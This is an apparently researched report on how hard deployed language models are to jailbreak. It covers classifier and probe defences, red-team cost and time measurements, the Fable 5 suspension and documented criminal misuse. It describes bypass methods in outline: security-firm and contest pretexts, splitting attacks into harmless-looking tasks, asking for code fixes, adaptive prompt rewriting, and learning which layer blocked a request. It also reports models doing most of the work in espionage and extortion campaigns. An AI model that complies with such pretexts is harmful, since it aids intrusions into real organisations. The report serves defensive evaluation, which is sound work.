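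O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering the dangerous text out of the pretraining data. Their *Deep Ignorance* study found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted long retraining on the missing material, and anyone who has collected that much of it already has most of what they could get from the model. Filtering is the only method here that doesn't depend on predicting the attacker's prompts, because no prompt can draw out knowledge that a model lacks and can't infer.

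That last condition is the main uncertainty. The small models in that study can't work out much advanced biology from general principles, but a far more capable model might work out some of what was filtered out. A web search could also supply the missing information, because the filtered models could still use information placed in the prompt. A company can restrict searches on its own service, but not on copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

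Filtering suits biology better than programming, partly because the most dangerous biology is fairly specialised and most users never need it, so a developer can remove it without spoiling the product. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether someone wants to fix it or exploit it, and that skill grows out of ordinary programming, which is much of what companies sell. A model trained without any description of a particular attack can still examine code for weaknesses. It can also test an idea by running a program and try again within seconds, whereas a missing step in a laboratory procedure may take weeks of experiments to recover.

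Even in biology, filtering takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers, since a vaccine developer may need the same papers as an attacker. A company could keep an unfiltered model for approved users, but it would have to protect it by other means. Filtering doesn't help against fraud or harassment, which depend more on persuasive writing than on rare knowledge.

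## How much effort it takes to break systems now in service

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other safeguards around it, so an attacker has to defeat more than the model's training. Several teams have measured how much time or money it takes to break such a service, and their results seem to conflict at first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken every system it has tested. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four leading models it attacked, but an Italian laboratory collected hundreds of harmful answers from one of those two.

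### The layers around the model

An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the model's answer. Users see an answer appear word by word, so an output classifier has to score the text as the model writes it and stop the answer if the score gets too high. A probe is a much simpler classifier that uses the numbers inside the model instead of the text. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI also recommend monitoring the hidden reasoning of models that think before they answer, because signs of a harmful answer may appear there first.

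Other layers deal with users rather than messages. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, mentions banning malicious users, paying people who report jailbreaks, and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly. These measures limit how many prompts an attacker can send and how long a successful one stays useful, but they don't make any single prompt less likely to work. For example, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic fixed within weeks the cybersecurity jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. None of these layers protects an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

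### Classifiers trained from a written list

Anthropic's layers are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output classifiers meant to stop universal jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds, and the team multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned language models to distinguish the two kinds. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

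Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to make the model answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it got the model to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gave, no report contained answers to more than five.

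Some of these partial successes were probably less dangerous than they looked. In the best reports, participants often asked a milder version of the question, or drew out a very long answer that scored well with the automatic grader but wasn't much use. On the other hand, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, so no company could have sold it. Participants had also earned their money once an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger one.

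An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, was practical to use. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. But the participants had attacked the prototype, so in 2025 the Anthropic system that had survived thousands of hours of human attack was not the one that customers could tolerate.

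### A successor that costs much less

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed this gap. Their classifier judges each answer together with the request, because attackers had found ways to make an answer look harmless on its own. To save computation, they put a probe in front of it. The probe's estimate of the chance that an exchange is harmful is

σ(w · a + b),

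where a is the list of numbers inside the model at that point in the text, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed a, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

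Such a probe is harder to train than it looks from the formula, because most harmful answers begin harmlessly and a probe that learned to flag every word of them would raise constant false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and, in training, gave the most weight to the positions with the highest scores. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3.

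In service, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then blocks or allows each of those exchanges based on a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. The table compares this design with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is a single attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

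| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older system = 100%) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

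The percentages in the cost column are relative to the cost of other classifier systems, not to the cost of running the model they protect. If the older classifiers added about a quarter to that cost, as they did in 2025, the newest would add less than 1%.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions. This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is little data for estimating a rate. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the new system is cheaper to run is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

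All of these systems can be broken. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

An attack that gets past classifiers can also damage the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that had worked on the older classifiers. This loss may not last, since Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

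The low refusal rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about anything sensitive. Sharma and colleagues saw false alarms rise more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the probe in the newer system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided to block much legitimate security work, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's network, until it can better limit access to people it can trust.

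### When failure rates multiply

Suppose refusal training misses 10% of attacks and a classifier also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply these rates and conclude that only 1% of attacks get past both. That is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack which beats the model is no more likely than any other to beat the classifier. In general, if the layers miss shares p and q of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

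pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p and q both at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 1% to 5.5%. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, the correlation is 1, and the extra layer adds nothing.

Layers built by one company are likely to miss the same attacks, especially if they were trained on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The scores of the probe and a classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the larger of two separate classifiers also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and it took less compute. A layer that needs little compute can therefore add more protection than one that needs a lot,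 if its errors overlap less with those of the existing layers.

A correlation measured on old attacks can make the layers look more independent than they are against a determined attacker, who adapts and searches for prompts that both layers miss. An attacker can also need far fewer tries if they know which layer blocked each one. Suppose one random change in 1,000 defeats the model's refusal and another one in 1,000 defeats the classifier. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about a million tries to defeat both at once. If the attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt, and the two changes still work when combined, about 2,000 tries are enough. A service is therefore harder to attack if it responds the same way whichever layer blocks the request.

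Sharma and colleagues also assume that steps are independent when they illustrate how much incomplete answers help an attacker. If an attacker gets full detail on each step of a ten-step dangerous process 60% of the time, like their most successful participant, the chance of getting it on all ten is 0.6%. An attacker who can retry the missing steps, or fill them in from a textbook, would do much better.

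### Minutes and hours of expert work

AISI's experts measure a defence by how long they need to break it. They define a universal jailbreak as an attack that reliably extracts forbidden information, with answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They have found one for every system they have tested.

Some systems now take much longer to break. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, by having experts try to get help with biological misuse from each. They broke the older model in 10 minutes, but the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Part of the difference is that a publicly known jailbreak still worked on the older model, whereas the experts had to invent a new one for the newer model. The seven-hour figure therefore doesn't show how long it would take to reuse a jailbreak that someone had already discovered.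 The comparison may also understate the improvement, because the attackers had six more months of practice. Davies, who leads this work, says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders make progress.

The same model can be much harder to break for some kinds of harm than for others. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He also found that breaking recent models took from 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. These times are for specialists, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop a comparable attack.

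More capable models haven't proved much harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. More capable models did slightly better, but capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of roughly 0.3). This fits Davies's view that gains in resistance come from targeted spending.

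That contest was a joint project with Gray Swan AI, which runs public competitions and is also paid by AI companies to test their models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports an account from Gray Swan's chief executive, Fredrikson. He says that in September 2024 contestants broke some open-weight models within minutes and usually broke even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. By his account, companies have since made their models substantially more robust, and fewer people now have the skill to attack them. Even so, he thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan's largest contest, held in the autumn of 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, dealt with prompt injection rather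 than jailbreaks.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. An experienced attacker put together 500 jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues had a program make 1,000 more by combining techniques at random. They ran all of them on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area, or about 54 of 72.

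The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues divided the cost of the search by the number found, which gave an average of about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The whole search must therefore have cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower average of $24 for Grok in cybersecurity.

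An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success. Their imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests to be reasonably sure that they are reliable. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × N/W × R,

where c is the price of one query and s is the share of candidates that survive the eight-request screen. N is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both stages, and R is a correction that raises the cost if the successful ones are near-copies of each other. For example, if a query costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates survive the screen, one in 100 passes both stages and R is 1, the attacker should expect to spend about $128.

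The table gives these estimates and the share of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak that each company's service blocked before the model could answer. Each percentage is an average across two equally large sets of requests.

| Subject | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% blocked, none found | 90%, none found | 99%, none found | 82%, none found |
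| Chemical | 100%, none found | 1%, none found | 1%, $307 | 39%, $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%, none found | 11%, none found | 0%, $393 | 6%, $136 |
| Explosives | 100%, none found | 8%, none found | 0%, $316 | 0%, $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 100%, none found | 88%, none found | 0%, $581 | 0%, $206 |

Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they put the cost of finding one at more than $14,200. That estimate depends on how many candidates they tested, and a longer search without success would have raised it. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true share of successful ones could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The estimate also applies only to someone who picks combinations at random from the same collection. Skill can make the search many times cheaper. On Grok, 77% of the experienced attacker's jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the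 random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and they didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would give an attacker any real uplift. The dollar figures cover only queries and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking the four services than for estimating the actual cost of an attack.

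The prices also don't include what attackers lose when they get caught. Red-teamers in Cunningham and colleagues' study made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Even if a company flagged only one attempt in ten and closed each account after 50 flags, it would close about 400 accounts over that many attempts.

### Hundreds of harmful answers from a well-defended model

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about Fable 5. He heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). His lab developed HackAgent, the attack software used in the study, which AI4I offers as an open-source toolkit. AI4I (2026) has announced the lab's first industrial partnership, with the company HikmaAI. The lab doesn't sell the toolkit, but it has an interest in showing that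 automated attacks find problems.

The first version of the study, from June 2026, covered Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. A revision added Fable 5.1 and adopted a stricter standard, counting an answer as harmful only if at least four of five language models from different companies rated it harmful. By this standard, the attacks obtained 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, 1,315 from Opus 4.8 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 figure comes from only two of the four kinds of attack.

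The study used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects including malware, insults, copyright and financial advice. Fable 5 gave 620 harmful answers in about 66,000 attempts, a rate of just under 1%. Only six of those answers concerned cybersecurity, compared with 289 of Opus 4.8's. Most of the subjects are therefore outside the narrow areas where companies concentrate their classifiers. Not all of the answers were trivial, however, since 78 of Fable 5's concerned child safety.

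Attacks that adapted succeeded far more often than fixed ones. A program that rewrote its prompts in response to the model's replies succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, usually within a step or two. Fixed disguises succeeded on at most 0.2% of attempts. This supports Timm and colleagues' warning that their fixed attacks are a weak test.

The count also depends on the judges. For the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate against Fable 5 was 2.7%. It would have been 4.5% if one judge's vote had been enough and 0.8% if all five had needed to agree. Franco read some of the answers himself and found no systematic errors, but nobody has checked a large sample.

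Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from returning no answer, which it did on 44% of these attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the adaptive program succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco therefore distinguishes declining to engage from resisting an attack. The distinction helps in understanding the models, but a company would reasonably count an empty reply as a success for its safeguards. The unanswered requests may also have been the most dangerous ones, which would make the remaining attempts a poor basis for comparison. Even excluding unanswered attempts, a different attack, which reworded the request persuasively once, succeeded less often on Fable 5 (0.7%) than on Opus 4.8 (3.1%).

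Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is the newest model in any of these campaigns, and it did worse than its predecessor, Fable 5. The two kinds of attack succeeded on 8.2% of attempts, three times the rate for Fable 5, and the success rate of the single persuasive rewording rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. But on child safety, the adaptive program's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A new release can evidently become easier to break in one area and harder in another, so a good result for one version is weak evidence that the next will do well.

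### How the results fit together

Fable 5 can give hundreds of harmful answers and still have no known universal jailbreak, because the two tests set very different thresholds. Attacks that succeed on 2.7% of requests would succeed on about two out of 72, whereas FAR.AI required about 54 for a universal jailbreak. Franco's program could also write a new prompt for every request, while each of FAR.AI's jailbreaks had to work across a whole subject without being rewritten. Franco's test is therefore more relevant to someone who wants one abusive letter, and FAR.AI's to someone who needs reliable help with every stage of making a weapon.

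AISI's perfect record is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break two models. AISI's experts can study a system for hours, adjust to its replies and invent new attacks, while FAR.AI ran a fixed set of combinations. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had fixed the June jailbreak. AISI's published times come from models released before November 2025, so they don't measure how long Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would last against the same experts.

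A model's failure rate can depend on whether an attack takes one message or several. *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 commercial models by the security vendor Cisco, found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.2% of single-message attacks and 11.2% of multi-message attacks. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, while three Amazon models did better in the longer conversations. Reports of a success rate should therefore describe the attacker as well as the judge and the number of tries.

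### How much refusal training contributes

Sharma and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the model's training from that of the layers around it. They ran a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming campaign on different versions of the system.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with an input classifier | 2% |
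| Safety-trained model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training reduced the number of successes by a factor of about 1.1, and the classifiers reduced it by a further factor of 28. Every prompt in the set of generated jailbreaks had worked on a model without safety training. 86% still worked on the safety-trained model, and fewer than 5% worked once classifiers were added.

These figures probably understate how well refusal training works. The red-teamers were attacking a safety-trained model, so they had little reason to send prompts it would obviously refuse. Many had also watered down their questions to get past the safeguards, which is why even the unprotected model gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also dates from 2024, before much of the recent work on training.

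FAR.AI's results show more clearly what refusal training does well. When Timm and colleagues asked Gemini about explosives without a jailbreak, the service blocked none of the 72 requests in advance, yet Gemini gave a harmful answer to only one, even after ten tries at each. Refusal training most likely stopped the rest. A jailbreak that defeated it cost an estimated $316. In biology, where the service blocked almost every plain request in advance, the search found no universal jailbreak.

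GPT-5.6 Sol is the main exception to this pattern. Its service blocked few plain requests about chemical weapons or explosives before the model started responding, but no universal jailbreak worked there either. OpenAI may have trained this model to refuse more reliably, or it may check the model's reasoning and answers once the model starts writing them, but outsiders can't tell which.

Anthropic relies on separate safeguards to give different customers different levels of access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic can loosen for selected users without training a new model.

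In the most heavily defended subjects, most of the measured gain against skilled attackers comes from classifiers and the companies' continual testing and fixing. Refusal training handles ordinary harmful requests and covers the many subjects that have no dedicated classifier, where AISI's experts needed only minutes to break the safeguards. Separating these contributions more exactly would require the same people to attack a current model with its classifiers on and again with them off, which only the companies can arrange.

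## What jailbreaks have led to in real use

Red-teamers report the jailbreaks they find to the developer instead of using them as criminals do, so red-team results don't show how much harm jailbreaks do in practice. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak with the largest known consequences in 2026, which led to Anthropic's most capable public model being taken off the market for more than two weeks. There is no public evidence that anyone used the jailbreak in an attack.

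### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and described it in its launch post as "made safe for general use". It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had decided less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind, and had given access to only a handful of organisations.

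Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private testers helped Anthropic attack the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this work took thousands of hours in total and no tester found a universal jailbreak. It adds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones in the future.

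Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the following days, mostly from unnamed sources. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

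At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter that placed both models under export controls. Under US rules, giving a controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

The letter didn't specify the security concern, and most of what is public about the government's case comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. The official wanted the government to have its own defences ready before any model at that level came out. Another source said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

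The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. Officials who had just learned of one successful bypass could not know within a day whether it would give access to the model's more dangerous abilities.

Some critics suspected other motives. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner, who pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) quoted analysts who noted that Amazon also sells rival models. But the report could have been accurate even if Amazon stood to gain from it.

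### What the Amazon researchers had found

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security and sits on a US Commerce Department advisory committee. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had given Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to fix the code instead, it wrote patches. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

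Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both accounts may refer to the same kind of output, since a script that tests a patch often has to try the attack the patch should stop. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a request to fix code to look for weaknesses.

Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need the model most for repairing code, and nobody can remove that ability without making the model less useful to them. Anthropic takes a middle position. Its classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and Anthropic says the technique got past the block on requests in this margin but not on the dangerous ones.

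To find out whether the technique gave attackers any added capability, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In an open letter, about 100 security professionals also argued that other models could do this work, though Moussouris, who signed it, says the other signatories had not read the Amazon report.

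These tests are good evidence that the flaws in the report gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. They are less informative about the technique itself. Many models can find known flaws and simple planted ones, so the comparison could hardly have revealed an advantage for Fable. The same request might have led Fable to patch a subtle flaw that no other public model would notice. Checking this would require trying the technique on code with flaws that are much harder to find, and the tests Anthropic describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

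### The model's return and the cost of the fix

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). On 30 June it lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

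Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that any answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and that government testers agreed both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will do against someone who adapts or who repeats the technique many times.

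The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Users may therefore still learn much the same about those flaws from a different model. The classifier could help more with harder flaws that only Fable can find.

Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and must now do some of their defensive work with a weaker model, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models. Her argument is strongest for tasks that those models do equally well. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many legitimate requests the new classifier blocks, so it is hard to judge how much defenders have lost.

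Amazon found a jailbreak, as Anthropic had said to expect. The available evidence suggests that it was mild, yet the model was withdrawn from every user. Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. AISI's record supports this objection, since its experts have broken every system they have tested. A government that recalls models for any jailbreak is in effect demanding perfect refusal. But officials had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale for doing so.

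### Attackers who got past refusals

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect, and some describe attacks with real victims. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms.

Three months later, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, much like the attacks that Glukhov and Sun and their colleagues analysed. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them.

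Claude's refusals failed in this campaign, and monitoring stopped the attackers only after some of the break-ins. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating and closing accounts. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, since it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Anthropic didn't name the victims, which makes its report hard for outsiders to check.

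Other companies' reports from 2025 describe less dramatic misuse. In January, Google wrote that state-backed hackers had tried publicly available jailbreaks on its Gemini models without success. In November, it described a hacker linked to China who got past a refusal by claiming to be taking part in a hacking contest. OpenAI concluded in October that attackers mostly used its models to do familiar things faster and did not gain new abilities from them.

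By June 2026, several independent attackers were using similar pretexts to get models to write working attack code, according to Securitricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026). They presented their requests as legitimate security research, then used the code against real installations of five applications. The models had copied traces of the pretext into passwords and other text in the code, which gave the attackers away. The summary doesn't give the number of attacks that succeeded.

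A month later, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on research by the security company Cato Networks into a seller known as Trim. On 31 March, Trim posted six methods on a Russian-language forum for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus models. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a finished product there that scanned websites for weaknesses. It combined a jailbroken Opus 4.8 with another company's model, GLM-5, and 14 conventional scanning tools.

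The forum posts are good evidence that Trim was trying to sell such a tool. Trim's figures, including a 90% success rate for one of the jailbreaks and a full report on any target in under ten minutes, are only advertising. Mascellino mentions no victims, and the conventional scanners could have done much of the work without Claude. The tool also ran on Opus 4.8, not the more heavily guarded Fable 5, although Trim said one of its prompts came from leaked Fable 5 instructions.

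Trim's posts also suggest that closing accounts is a weaker deterrent than it appears. Trim said the access key for Claude cost $4 from a reseller on the messaging service Telegram. If each key belonged to a separate account and each account was closed after 50 tries, 1,000 tries would take 20 accounts and cost $80. Attackers can also switch providers, and Trim recommended three other companies' models for requests that Claude still refused.

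### Public claims about every leading model

People outside AI companies claim to have jailbroken nearly every leading model, often within days of its release. In August 2025, the security firm NeuralTrust said it had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5 in 24 hours, after taking two days with Grok-4, according to a report reposted on Slashdot. Tenable, another security firm, also said it had jailbroken GPT-5 within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI had introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5, so the claims suggest that attackers soon found ways around the new method too.

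Both firms got the model to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Such instructions are easy to find elsewhere, so the answers show that a safeguard failed but not that an attacker gained anything. Both firms also sell security products, so jailbreaking a famous new model is good publicity for them.

The broadest of these claims has better backing. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of security flaws and is based at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One jailbreak affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven of them. Almost the same wording worked on all the affected services, so prompts could at that time transfer between unrelated companies' models. The center rated both jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but warned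 that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing or malware.

In October 2026, the news site Transformer jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 through a long conversation and obtained an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in the midterm elections. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the plan proposed 135 fake personas and another 3,000 accounts that would post up to 9,000 comments a day. It also named three target cities and estimated how likely the operation was to be caught. Nobody carried out the plan, and the test could not show whether it would have kept anyone from voting or was better than what a political consultant could write.

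A single published answer doesn't show whether the jailbreak works every time or once in a thousand tries, and the answer may contain errors that only an expert would notice. Someone also has to establish which safeguard the attacker got past. Anthropic and the hacker who claimed a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch disagreed about this.

### When outsiders report a jailbreak

On 5 December 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic had failed to act on jailbreak reports (*Anthropic*, 2026). The researcher had found seven jailbreaks that worked on various companies' models, including two that worked on Claude. The models' answers included instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Anthropic had marked the two Claude jailbreaks as "resolved", but the researcher says that one of them,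 known as Inception, still worked with exactly the same prompts a few days before the company's stock market listing. The researcher also says that Anthropic did not answer further reports.

Parts of this story have independent support. According to Ainauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, the article links to an *IEEE Spectrum* piece about Dave Kuszmar's work. The CERT Coordination Center, which spells his name slightly differently, credits him with reporting Inception. According to its records, it notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and had received no statement from the company by late April. The claim that the old prompts still work rests on the researcher's word, and iGuRu.gr doesn't report that anyone else has repeated the test.

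It is plausible, though, because Struppek and colleagues found that an unchanged public jailbreak still worked on a new DeepSeek model. If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic had known about Inception for well over a year. Blocking the exact wording would have been easy, and the researcher says even a basic list of banned prompts would have caught it. Such a block would have done little against a determined attacker, who could reword the prompt, but it would have stopped people who only copy jailbreaks from the internet.

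Other companies besides Anthropic failed to answer. The CERT Coordination Center notified seven companies and lists a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and promised further improvements. According to the note, various unnamed companies had also provided statements and changed their services. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* documents another researcher's 94 days of trying to report a different flaw to Anthropic, which responded twice. This is also one side's account.

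By contrast, Anthropic had a fix for the technique in Amazon's report within 18 days of the export controls. Amazon, which had found the technique, was an important investor in Anthropic, and a government order was keeping Anthropic's best model offline. Anthropic later opened a programme for researchers to submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The programme might not have helped the discoverer of Inception, which mostly concerns subjects other than cybersecurity.

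### What nobody can observe

Reports of misuse include only the cases that someone detected. Ten known cases would mean about 20 in total if investigators catch half of them, or about 1,000 if they catch one in a hundred. Nobody knows the actual rate, and the known cases are probably not typical. The attackers described in the Securitricks summary left traces of their pretext in their code, which more careful attackers would have removed.

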